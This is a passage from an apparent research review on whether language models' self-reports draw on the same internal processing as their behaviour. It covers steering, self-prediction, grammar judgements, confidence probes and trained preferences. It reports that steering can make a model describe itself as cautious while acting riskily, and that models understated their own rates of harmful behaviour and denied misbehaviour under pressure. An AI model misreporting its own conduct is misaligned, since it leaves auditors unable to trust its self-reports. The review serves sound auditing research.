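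On a balanced personality questionnaire, this bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. It also affected the games, where the models' apparent consistency largely disappeared when the risky option was sometimes A and sometimes B.

DOSPERT has no reversed items, so any push towards higher ratings looks like a greater appetite for risk. The BFI has 16, but they are unevenly distributed, with only two among the ten openness statements. If steering raised every rating by one unit, the DOSPERT score would rise by 1 and the combined BFI risk score by about 0.4. One of the personality directions had a similar effect, raising all five traits, including conscientiousness, which should have fallen. Openness rose most.

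Agreement bias probably doesn't fully explain the effect on self-report. Kocielnik and colleagues built directions for endorsing questionnaire statements and removed them, along with other surface features, from the steering vectors. About two-thirds of the effect remained.

### Taking risks or choosing large numbers

Task instructions moved both outputs, so they are the best candidate for a shared representation of risk. But following an instruction such as "Flip as many cards as possible" also means choosing a large number. To separate risk from large numbers, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 directions for wording, quantities and answer formats. One contrasts "Always choose a large number" with the opposite instruction, using neutral questions such as how many copies to print.

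After they removed these 12 directions from the steering vectors, the vectors from task instructions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour (14% with a different way of averaging). The remaining effect was never reliably larger than that of random directions, even with stronger steering. Vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%. The quantity directions also had large effects by themselves. A direction from "Always turn over many cards", which doesn't mention risk, changed behaviour in the card game more than the command to take maximum risks did.

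Kocielnik and colleagues call the quantity cues a shortcut, though they allow that the cues may express part of the intended policy. Taking a risk in this game means turning many cards, so a disposition to take risks has to lead to a large number at some point. Removing quantity could therefore remove a real step between the disposition and the choice. The 32% is good evidence that task instructions affect the game largely through quantity, but weaker evidence that they carry no information about risk.

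The directions for large numbers also affected questionnaire answers. On the BFI, their effects were comparable to those of some personality directions, perhaps because a rating is also a number. The model's actions in the game and its questionnaire answers may therefore share representations partly because both involve choosing a number.

### Separate directions that need some of the same processing

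The directions that move behaviour and those that move self-report have little geometric overlap. The average cosine, ignoring sign, was 0.41 higher between directions that move the same output than between directions that move different ones. A permutation test can't add much because seven directions can be divided into groups of two and five in only 21 ways, so the *p*-value can't fall below about 0.048. The gap was large in all four models, which is more convincing evidence.

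Kocielnik and colleagues then subtracted from each steering vector whatever it had in common with the directions for the other output. Task instructions kept 97% of their effect on behaviour and 102% of their effect on self-report, and the model's own choices kept 92% of their effect on behaviour. This is better evidence than the cosines, since a small overlap can matter a great deal. In one case, removing surface features shortened a task-instruction vector by only 5% but cost 59% of its effect. (By Pythagoras, a loss of 5% in length corresponds to a cosine of about 0.3 with the part removed.)

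Removing directions from the model's activations at every layer and position caused larger losses. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the other directions that move the same output, task instructions kept 61% of their effect on behaviour and the model's own choices kept 40%. The two kinds of personality description kept 38% and 32% of their effects on self-report. These losses show that directions for the same output depend on one another. Removing the own-choice directions, which hardly affect self-report when added, left task instructions with only 29% of their effect on self-report, and this result is the most relevant to sharing between outputs. Kocielnik and colleagues report this dependence without interpreting it.

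In a further experiment, removing the 12 surface directions from the activations abolished the intended effects of steering on self-report, although the model could still answer. Removing 12 random directions left the effects almost intact. The vectors may therefore start out separate and later share the processing that turns a state into a rating or a number of cards. However, removing the surface directions also shifted the answers without any steering, so it may just have disrupted how the model produces answers.

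### Making reports and behaviour disagree

If one direction controls both outputs, no mixture of directions should be able to push them apart. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues combined a behaviour direction *B* with a self-report direction *S*:

*v* = (1 − *β*)*B* ± *βS*.

They rescaled the result to a fixed length and varied *β* from 0.3 to 0.7. *B* always pushes towards risk, while *S* pushes towards it with a plus sign and away from it with a minus sign. If *B* and *S* were the same direction, the minus version would equal (1 − 2*β*)*B*, which changes direction at *β* = 0.5, but reported and enacted risk would still always move together.

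With the plus sign, the two outputs moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With the minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Making a model sound more cautious while it took more risks was about as easy as the reverse. The first outcome is worse for an audit, although producing it this way requires access to the model's activations.

These percentages count only the direction of each change, so even a very small change in the wrong direction counts. They also leave out DOSPERT for Qwen and OLMo, where the self-report directions didn't raise the score. Including those results lowers the overall rate from 77% to 70.5%. Raising *β* from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the rate of self-report reversals from 66% to 87%, but reduced the effect on the card game from 42.4 to 8.8 units.

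Ministral was an informative exception. One direction from its card-game choices also raised its DOSPERT score by 15 units, far beyond the random range, and mixtures with that direction produced opposite movements only 38% of the time on that questionnaire. In this model, then, the choices and the self-descriptions do seem to have something in common. (The units are least reliable for DOSPERT, because a model's response to random directions there says little about its response to real ones.)

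### How far the result reaches

A card game and a question about skydiving have no input in common, so different representations are much less surprising here than for a refusal and a harm judgment about the same request. Two studies reduced the mismatch between questionnaire and task. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into matching scenarios and found that the self-reports of 25 models still predicted their behaviour poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) replaced human personality traits with traits on which models differ, and only self-reported verbosity matched the models' behaviour. These results make it less likely that a poor match between questionnaire and task explains the gap between self-reports and behaviour, but both studies compare only outputs,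 so they don't show what happens inside the models.

The "behaviour" in the steering study is also close to a self-report. The model says how many cards it would turn, without turning any or seeing a result, and Kocielnik and colleagues read the probabilities of the possible numbers. For the balloon game, valid answers received only about 4% of the probability, since the models rarely replied with a bare number. The study therefore compares a general self-description with a specific statement of intent, and provides less evidence about an agent that makes many decisions, sees the results and loses something when it is wrong.

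It covers one trait in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Risk-taking may be an unusually hard case, since people's questionnaire answers only weakly match their behavior in games. Honesty held up much better across conversations in the 11 larger models.

The outcome may also depend on how researchers look for a direction. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, optimised a single steering vector to make Gemma-2-9B choose risky options, and the model then described itself as risk-seeking in every test answer. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*: fine-tuning of this kind often amounts to adding one constant vector that pushes the model towards a general concept. A push towards "risk" could change both the choices and the self-description,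 even if neither normally depends on the other.

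## Predicting one's own answer to a question

Researchers can show a model an exact prompt and ask how it would respond, rather than asking it to describe itself in general. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) used questions such as "Suppose you were asked the following", followed by a prompt and "What is the second character of your output?" If the prompt is "Near the summits of Mount" and the model would continue with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u".

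A model can correctly predict its own answer without using information that only it has. For example, many models would continue a familiar phrase in the same way, so any of them could predict the continuation. The central control is therefore to have a second model predict the first model's answers. If the second model does equally well, the first model's predictions about itself need not depend on anything that only it has.

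In work by Comsa and Shanahan, described in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model that had just written a sentence could correctly identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. But a different model, given the same prompt and sentence, could infer the temperature just as accurately. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) made a similar comparison for experiments in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers with access only to the input text predicted the labels as well as the models did.

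### Training a second model on the first one's behaviour

The comparison is fair only if the second model has had a chance to learn how the first behaves. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same kind and number of examples. Each example paired a hypothetical question with a property of the model's actual response, such as its second character, whether a number was even, or whether the model had picked the more wealth-seeking option. They asked for a property rather than the whole response because a model could predict the whole response by ignoring the words "Suppose you were asked" and responding to the prompt. The models had to answer without written reasoning, and the test prompts came from new datasets.

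Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model did better on itself, so a difference in general ability can't explain the gap. More data didn't close the gap either, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. Self-prediction did depend on training, since GPT-4o predicted itself correctly only 32.6% of the time beforehand, barely better than always guessing the most common response.

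Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its response had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had relied on a stored self-description, as in Morris and Plunkett's causal bypassing, its predictions should have kept matching the old behaviour.

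They suggest that the model simulates itself, working out "Fuji" in earlier layers and then extracting the "u" in later ones. The prediction would then reuse the computation behind the action. They didn't look inside the models to check this, but the idea fits the tasks on which self-prediction failed. The models did no better than a baseline that always guesses the most common response when predicting the length of their response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Many of these properties don't exist until the model has written a lot of text, so a single pass through the network probably can't simulate them.

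Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting its own sycophancy, which is much more useful for an auditor to know about than the second character of a word. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway it, and GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

Lindsey gives a less demanding explanation of the successes, in which a model has access to its own learned abstractions but needs no awareness of how it processes a prompt. Llama and GPT-4o, for example, have slightly different associations with "Near the summits of Mount". Llama could use its own associations both to continue the phrase and to answer the question, without representing them as facts about Llama. The action and the answer would still share a representation, but comparing models can't show which one. Identifying it requires a test of the mechanism,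 such as Atkinson and colleagues' test for learned preferences.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (how they respond to inputs). This ability did not trivially transfer across models or tasks.

### Grammar judgements and sentence probabilities

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that GPT-4o may be a poor stand-in for Llama in Binder and colleagues' control, because the two models come from different developers. A model that closely resembles Llama might predict Llama's answers almost as well as Llama itself does.

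They tested 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. Some were versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. The models received pairs of sentences with one small grammatical difference, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here" (an invented example). Song and colleagues measured how much more likely a model was to write one sentence than the other:

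Δ<sub>direct</sub> = log *P*(*S*<sub>1</sub>) − log *P*(*S*<sub>2</sub>).

They also asked questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and calculated a similar score from the probabilities of the two possible replies, averaged over both orders of the sentences. The first score measures what the model does with language, and the second measures how it answers questions about language.

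Both scores usually favoured the grammatical sentence, but their chance-corrected agreement was only about 0.25. Song and colleagues then focused on 294 pairs that at least some models got wrong. On these pairs, the correlation between a model's answers and its own sentence probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The correlation was about the same with the probabilities of a near-copy of the model, and only about 0.03 lower with those of an unrelated model.

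Song and colleagues tested whether a model's answers match its own probabilities more closely than the similarity between models predicts. They found no such same-model effect, but a model with access to its own probabilities might not show one. Suppose a model's answers depended on its sentence probabilities and correlated with them at 0.20. If another model's probabilities correlated with the first model's at 0.6, they would correlate with the first model's answers at 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12. For a near-copy, the correlation would be almost 0.20. The match would rise with similarity, with no extra increase for the model itself. However, the models' own probabilities matched their answers slightly less closely than the similarity between models predicted, which counts against this kind of access.

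The result was the same when the models chose between two words to continue a text, even for random sequences of words with no correct continuation. So the models' shared knowledge of the right answers can't be the whole explanation.

The questions were about English grammar, not about the model. A sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are, which need not affect a model's answer about grammar. The low agreement between probabilities and answers is therefore good evidence that writing a sentence and judging it use partly different information, but weaker evidence about whether a model could predict its own choice if asked.

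### Describing oneself or AI models in general

Auditors want to know how often a model would give in to pressure, misuse a tool or lie. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models predict such rates for themselves. They used nine evaluations and nine models, and ran three of the models both with and without reasoning. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, the model answers questions from many academic subjects, and a user then insists on a different option. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model abandoned correct answers in each subject and asked it to predict these rates.

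The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates. In the last column, the prediction for each model is the average of the other models' predictions about themselves.

| What the models were shown | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
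| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The answers were highly repeatable (reliability 0.8 to 0.95) but not specific to the model that gave them. Averaging over several models removes some noise, which favours the last column. In a fairer comparison, each model's answers about the exact items correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

This could have happened if the models had no distinctive behaviour to report, but in some evaluations they had a lot. On knowledge questions, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. The share was about 97% in one evaluation of whether an airline's customer-service agent breaks company policy, so self-knowledge could have explained much of the variation there.

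Blandfort and Pawar also estimated the highest correlation that noise in the measured rates would allow and left out cases where noise outweighed the real differences. Even when models could see the exact items, the typical self-prediction reached only 27% of that limit.

A *list experiment*, a method borrowed from survey research, tested whether the models were withholding accurate answers about their own behaviour. The model sees a list of behaviours and reports only how many it would engage in, so it never has to disclose any particular one. If the average count is 2.1 without the sensitive behaviour on the list and 2.5 with it, the implied rate of that behaviour is 40%. In six smaller models and four evaluations, the rates estimated this way had a correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour.

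This makes withholding less likely as a general explanation, but it did occur. In an evaluation of misuse under pressure, the models denied that they would misbehave in any of the situations. Their answers about AI agents in general varied between situations and correlated at 0.26 with the models' own behaviour. The models had apparently withheld something, though it was general knowledge about AI agents.

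The models might also have imagined different situations from the ones in the tests. If so, their self-reports should fit their behaviour in new scenarios written from the same descriptions better than their behaviour in the original tests. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write such scenarios and measured behaviour in them. Self-reports correlated more strongly with behaviour in the new scenarios for demographic bias (0.53 against 0.35), but not for choosing wrong answers to earn more points (−0.02 against 0.18) or breaking airline policy (−0.14 against 0.47). For sycophancy, both correlations were close to zero.

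Showing the model the exact item leaves almost no room for misunderstanding. In the sycophancy evaluation, the model saw the question and the user's objection, then predicted its own outcome. Seeing the item improved the predictions considerably, but predictions about AI agents in general were just as good. In the evaluations with long interactions, the model saw only the opening, so it may not have foreseen how the interaction would develop.

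A further experiment on knowledge questions gave some sign of a shared process. When Blandfort and Pawar asked a model how another, named model would score on specific items, its predictions matched its own scores (0.28) better than the other model's (0.21). Reading a question probably makes the model try to answer it, and this attempt affects the prediction whether it is about itself or another model. If so, the action and the answer share processing, but the model is not using that processing as knowledge of itself. The result is tentative because a related self-advantage on the same evaluation disappeared in the final test data.

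Asking about "you" reliably changed the rates that models estimated. Given only a description, models put their own rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour they were trained on, but the training changed that behaviour, so a model's predictions could partly describe how it behaved before fine-tuning. The gains did not transfer broadly to other evaluations.

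They offer an explanation that would reconcile their results with Binder and colleagues'. The network represents the next word of a response in the same pass that produces it, so training can teach the model to report a property of that word. But no single pass represents how often the model would give in across many conversations. That rate is only a consequence of the weights, and the model would have to learn it as a separate fact.

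### Confidence and accuracy

A single forward pass could represent whether a model knows the answer to a particular question. In *SCIURus* (NAACL 2025), Teplica, Liu and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence depends on the same parts of the network as its accuracy. They sampled 32 answers to each question from each of eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They then trained a probe on each model's last-layer activations at the end of the question to predict the share of answers that would be correct.

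In one experiment, they blanked out the subject of a question, such as the name in "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?", by replacing its initial token vectors with zeros. They then restored the original activations at one place at a time. Let *m* be the probability of the correct answer's first token and *p* the probe's confidence. If both depend on the same places, they should recover in proportion:

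(*m*<sub>restored</sub> − *m*<sub>blank</sub>) / (*m*<sub>original</sub> − *m*<sub>blank</sub>) = (*p*<sub>restored</sub> − *p*<sub>blank</sub>) / (*p*<sub>original</sub> − *p*<sub>blank</sub>).

For example, if blanking the name lowers *m* from 0.8 to 0.2 and restoring one place raises it to 0.5, the probe's confidence should also recover half of what it lost. In most cases, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in *m*.

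Teplica and colleagues also set the output of individual attention and feed-forward layers to zero. Layers that mattered more for accuracy tended to matter more for the probe's confidence too. This relationship was stronger than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

This is some of the better evidence for sharing because it comes from interventions, but the design makes a positive result likely. The probe reads the same last-layer activations that produce the answer, and it is trained to predict the answer's accuracy. Damage to any earlier layer will therefore tend to change both the answer and the probe's output. Zeroing a layer can also disrupt the model's language generally. Finally, the confidence estimate comes from the probe, and the model might state a different confidence if asked.

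The two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. For a question about who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability that the model would answer "Google".

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, applied the cross-model control to such probes. They predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model that had read the same question. On the full test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage, partly because both models were right or both were wrong on about 75% to 80% of the questions. On the questions where only one was right, the model's own activations predicted correctness about 5% better for factual questions but no better for mathematical ones.

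The advantage on factual questions is somewhat inflated. If Llama's activations carry a signal that Llama will succeed, a probe trained on them to predict Qwen's success will normally use that signal too. On questions where exactly one of the two models succeeds, the signal pushes the probe towards the wrong prediction about Qwen. The comparison therefore favours a model's own activations, which makes the absence of any advantage in mathematics more convincing. For facts, a model's activations still seem to contain information about its own chances that another model's activations lack, possibly whether it retrieved the fact.

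### Rating questions that change the state

A model's answer can also fail to reflect an earlier state because the question changes the model's state before it answers. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. After each reply, they asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was "right now", from 0 to 9. They left the questions and ratings out of the continuing conversation, so neither could affect later replies.

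Martorell and Bianchi also trained a probe for each state on replies written under contrasting instructions, such as to be happy or sad. These probes may measure the mood the text expresses, and the researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences.

To isolate the effect of the question, they compared the probe's score at the start of the model's answer with its score at the start of the model's next ordinary reply. Only the user's latest message differed. The rating question shifted the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it by just as much, so the shift had little to do with asking about feelings.

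In the cases with a clear positive relationship, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in the model's ratings when read over the reply before the question, and 13.6% when read at the start of the answer. Some of that increase may occur because the activations at the start of the answer already determine which number the model will write.

When choosing a number, the model could still attend to the activations from its earlier reply, which the question can't have altered. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that the model did this.

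Steering along the probes' directions changed the ratings as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the state. So the ratings can depend on these directions. However, Martorell and Bianchi compared them with random directions only in the two smallest Llama models. In those models, four of the eight effects were larger than those of all 20 random directions.

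The ratings were also not very specific. In only 9 of the 32 combinations was a rating more closely related to the probe for its own state than to the probes for each of the other three states, and larger models did no better. The models' ratings of themselves rose and fell with their ratings of the user's state almost as much as with their ratings of "the assistant". Over the ten turns, the average ratings of happiness, interest and focus went up while the corresponding probe scores went down.

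## Learned preferences: when decisions and self-reports begin to share weights

Researchers can't easily check what a model reports about its preferences, because they rarely know exactly what those preferences are. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training known preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They used 100 fictional characters who each make one kind of decision. For example, Macbeth chooses between condos and Thor between refrigerators. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options. They then fine-tuned the models on 50 choices per character, without showing them the weights.

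Next, they tested whether the models could report the weights. In a fresh conversation, they asked the model to imagine being the character choosing between two options, and to state how heavily it weighted each attribute without giving its choice. Common sense doesn't help the model much, because a character with random weights is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

### Five weights for a hotel

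Atkinson and colleagues use the same setting, and in one of their prompts Prometheus chooses between two hotels. The hotels below are from that prompt, but the weights, reports and attribute ranges are made up for illustration.

| | Hotel A | Hotel B | Difference as a share of the range | Target weight | Weight recovered from choices | Accurate report | Common-sense guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
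| Distance to centre | 2.8 miles | 4.9 miles | −0.21 | −30 | −50 | −20 | −80 |
| Room size | 458 sq ft | 428 sq ft | 0.10 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Guest rating | 4.0 | 3.1 | 0.30 | −20 | 10 | −20 | 80 |
| Noise | 37 dB | 46 dB | −0.30 | 100 | 100 | 60 | −50 |
| Age of building | 0 years | 2 years | −0.10 | 50 | 30 | 50 | −10 |

To find out which hotel Prometheus prefers, multiply each difference *d* by its target weight *p* and add the results:

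Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>*d*<sub>i</sub> = 6.3 + 6 − 6 − 30 − 5 = −28.7.

The total is negative, so he prefers hotel B, mainly because it is noisier and this Prometheus likes noise. The training examples contain only the two hotels and the answer "B".

After training, the researchers estimate which weights the model has actually learned. They give it new pairs of hotels and fit a logistic regression, which assumes that the probability of choosing A is

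*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*d*<sub>i</sub></sup>)

and finds the weights *w* that best fit the model's choices. Atkinson and colleagues fit the model's probabilities instead of its final choices, since a 98% preference for A carries more information than a 52% one.

In the example, the recovered weights correlate at 0.93 with the target weights, so the model has learned to decide much as Prometheus should. The accurate report correlates at 0.84 with the recovered weights. The recovered weights are the right comparison because a report should match what the model does, even where that differs from the target. The guess correlates with them at 0.23 because Prometheus happens to like central hotels and large rooms, as most people do. Such coincidences largely cancel out over 100 characters.

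Plunkett and colleagues found that target and recovered weights correlated at 0.84 in GPT-4o and 0.87 in GPT-4o-mini. Recovered and reported weights correlated at 0.54 in GPT-4o and 0.50 in GPT-4o-mini. When they put the same questions to the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, the answers correlated with the recovered weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, respectively. So the fine-tuned models' reports contained information about the new preferences.

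### Where an accurate report could come from

Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature on self-reports, but they don't accept it as evidence that models monitor their own decisions. Fine-tuning could have stored a fact about each character's preferences, which the model later retrieves without using whatever produces its choices. This would be causal bypassing, the problem raised in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Plunkett and colleagues also allow for this possibility and take no position on whether the models introspect.

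Lindsey is more optimistic about a simpler case, in which a single steering vector makes a model both choose risky options and describe itself as risk-seeking. Lindsey thinks this suggests that models' awareness of their own tendencies is at least partly introspective. But the vector might change the self-description simply by making certain words more likely. Wang and colleagues checked which words were most closely aligned with such a vector, taken from a model trained to choose safe options. The top ten included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. In one of Bozoukov and colleagues' test questions, the model has to say in one word whether it prefers risk or safety. A vector that favours words about caution could produce the right answer directly, whether or not it also affected any choices.

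Bozoukov and colleagues also produced self-descriptions of this kind with very little training, by making the simplest possible change to one matrix in one layer. A model trained this way to write insecure code described its code as insecure in 85% of answers, compared with 82% when they trained every layer. The vectors for insecure code and for risk-taking had little in common, and swapping one for the other produced the matching self-description in at most 22% of answers. So each vector seems to push the model towards one theme rather than draw on general self-knowledge.

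A push towards a single theme doesn't explain Prometheus's report as well, because it is unlikely to make a model report −20 for distance and 60 for noise as Prometheus, and five unrelated numbers as Thor. The character setting is therefore better suited to looking for a shared cause, but doing so requires access to the model's weights, which OpenAI doesn't give for GPT-4o.

### Accurate reports arrive late

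Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a *low-rank adapter*, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. Everything the model learns about the characters is then in the adapter, which researchers can switch off one layer at a time.

Before this training, all but the smallest model reported their preferences more accurately than chance, probably because the same common sense guided both their choices and their reports. After training, models of every size made good decisions, with correlations of about 0.9 between target and recovered weights. But their reports no longer matched their decisions, and the match began to return only in the 32-billion-parameter model.

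Atkinson and colleagues then adjusted the training settings for this largest model and saved copies of it during training. Each training step used 32 choices, so the model had trained on about 320 choices per character by step 1,000 and 960 by step 3,000.

| Training step | Target weights and decisions | Decisions and reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Between the two steps, decisions improved slightly and reports improved greatly, although the training data contained no reports. This resembles *grokking*, in which a network that fitted its training examples long ago suddenly starts to generalise to new ones, though here the improvement extends to a different task.

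Longer training doesn't always have this effect. Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest average of decision and report scores at step 2,000, so they selected this run partly for its accurate reports. They also trained Google's Gemma-4 models with 15 combinations. Some runs of the 31-billion-parameter version scored at least 0.9 on decisions and 0.8 on reports, but all the other runs with good decisions scored 0.3 or less on reports. None showed the delay; either the two scores rose together or the report score stayed low.

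### Preferences move to earlier layers

To find out where the adapter holds the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues switched off its layers cumulatively, once starting from the first layer and once from the last. At each stage, they measured how well the model's decisions and reports still matched the target weights. The layer at which half of the match is gone roughly locates the preferences. In the copy from step 3,000, this point came 5 to 6 layers (out of 64) earlier than in the copy from step 1,000. A Gemma model with accurate reports also held its preferences early.

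One possible explanation is that the original model already has a way of turning preferences into words and numbers, and that this process can use a new preference only if the preference is available before it runs. Similarly, the small arithmetic models could not check a sum they had already computed because the sum became available too late.

If this explanation is right, forcing preferences into early layers should improve the reports. Atkinson and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-14B, which had not learned to report accurately when they trained all 40 layers. This time they trained an adapter on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and froze the rest. Decisions were still good, with correlations of at least 0.75, and reports became markedly more accurate. The improvement could have come from the adapter being smaller, so they also tried freezing the early layers and training the rest. When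 they froze the first 5, 10 or 15 layers, reports correlated negatively with decisions, and when they froze the first 20 or more, the two were unrelated.

The frozen-layer test is stronger evidence than the earlier comparison between steps 1,000 and 3,000, because the researchers directly controlled which layers could change. The copies of the model from those two steps differ in everything it learned between them. The test still doesn't explain why preferences moved to earlier layers in the larger model, where no layers were frozen.

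The negative correlations are also unexplained. The fully trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had them too, so they tended to report roughly the opposite of what they did. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that small models hold their preferences only in a late form that leads to inaccurate reports. This could explain reports that are unrelated to the decisions, but not reports that are systematically wrong.

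The largest model did much better at the early training steps when Atkinson and colleagues let it reason in writing before it answered. They had trained it without written reasoning, and its reports without reasoning went through a pronounced early slump. With reasoning, their accuracy stayed fairly high throughout and ended at about the same level. (This comes from a single run.)

As with written-out sums, a preference that forms late could influence the report through what the model writes first. The model could also imagine a few choices while reasoning and infer its preference weights from them. In that case the report would depend on the preference, but only through text that any reader could interpret equally well. The accuracy scores can't distinguish between these possibilities.

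### Scoring every component on both tasks

Decisions and reports could use the same layers but depend on different weights within them. Atkinson and colleagues therefore compared which parts of an adapter matter for each task. They started from the copies saved at steps 1,000 and 3,000, froze both, and trained a much smaller adapter on top of each for one new character. The two small adapters in a pair had the same data, settings and starting values. They kept the 32 pairs in which both models decided well and gave usable reports, and the report score rose from below 0.3 on the earlier copy to above 0.9 on the later one.

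The scoring method refines the patching estimate that Bertolazzi and colleagues used for arithmetic, which multiplies a change by a single slope. Here, the researchers turn the small adapter up from zero to full strength and calculate the slopes at seven points. For each output of each adapter component, they multiply its contribution by the slope and average over the seven points. The result estimates how much that output changes the model's predictions, either for the choice between A and B or for the digits in the report.

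*Attribution similarity* is the cosine between the decision scores and the report scores. Suppose an adapter has three parts, with decision scores of (4, 3, 0) and report scores of (3, 4, 0). The cosine is (12 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the same parts matter for both. If the decision scores were (0, 0, 5) instead, the cosine would be 0.

The average was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). For reports, the adapter mattered most at layer 38 in both groups. For decisions, it mattered most at layer 38 in accurate reporters and at layer 49 in inaccurate ones. The groups therefore differed in where the models made their decisions, which fits the idea that reporting happens at a fixed layer and preferences must be available by that layer.

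Researchers can use the method without knowing what a report means, so it would work on a report in a language they can't read. However, it requires a good estimate of the slopes. The difference between the groups was only 0.06 to 0.10 with three points or fewer, and about 0.3 with four to six.

A more serious concern is that every accurate reporter was built on the copy from step 3,000 and every inaccurate one on the copy from step 1,000. The 64 adapters therefore use only two underlying models, which may differ in other ways that affect the similarity scores. Dropping the selection criteria doesn't solve this problem, although the difference was still 0.21 in ten pairs chosen without them.

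A comparison within one model avoids the problem. At step 1,000, the model's reports were much more accurate for some characters than for others, and Atkinson and colleagues checked whether attribution similarity was higher for the characters with more accurate reports. It was, but the correlation was only 0.20 (confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375), so similarity explained about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

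The test also can't classify a single model reliably. Among accurate reporters, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.26, so an accurate reporter one standard deviation below average scores 0.08, the same as the average inaccurate reporter. Atkinson and colleagues regard high similarity as sufficient evidence of an accurate report and low similarity as weak evidence against one. Some of the low scores may come from correct confabulators, whose reports are true for reasons unrelated to their decisions. If so, the scores overlap partly because the test measures grounding rather than accuracy, but checking this would require another way to tell which accurate reports are grounded.

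### Swapping the weights between tasks

The similarity scores are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues also tested directly whether the two tasks share weights. They ranked a small adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. If the matrices that matter most for choosing hotels also produce the report, switching on a few of them should be enough to restore the adapter's effect on the report.

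They measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. With *k* matrices switched on, the share recovered is

1 − *D*(full adapter, *k* matrices) / *D*(full adapter, no adapter).

If the model without the small adapter is 2.0 away from the full version, and switching on five matrices reduces that distance to 0.5, those five recover 75% of the effect. Accurate reporters needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many matrices as inaccurate ones to recover the same share.

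This is the most direct evidence that the two tasks share weights, because the researchers chose the matrices on one task and measured their effect on the other. However, randomly chosen matrices also recovered more in accurate reporters. Atkinson and colleagues take this as a further sign of sharing, but it could also mean that the effect is spread over more matrices in the accurate reporters' adapters, so that any subset recovers more of it. Part of the 8-to-12-fold difference would then depend little on which matrices matter for both tasks.

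Sharing is also easier to detect here than it would be in most models. Each preference is a weighted sum with five coefficients, the researchers know their correct values, and the adapter keeps what the model has just learned separate from everything else. A preference that developed during ordinary training would be mixed in with the rest of the model's weights and might not be a weighted sum.

### Training the reports themselves

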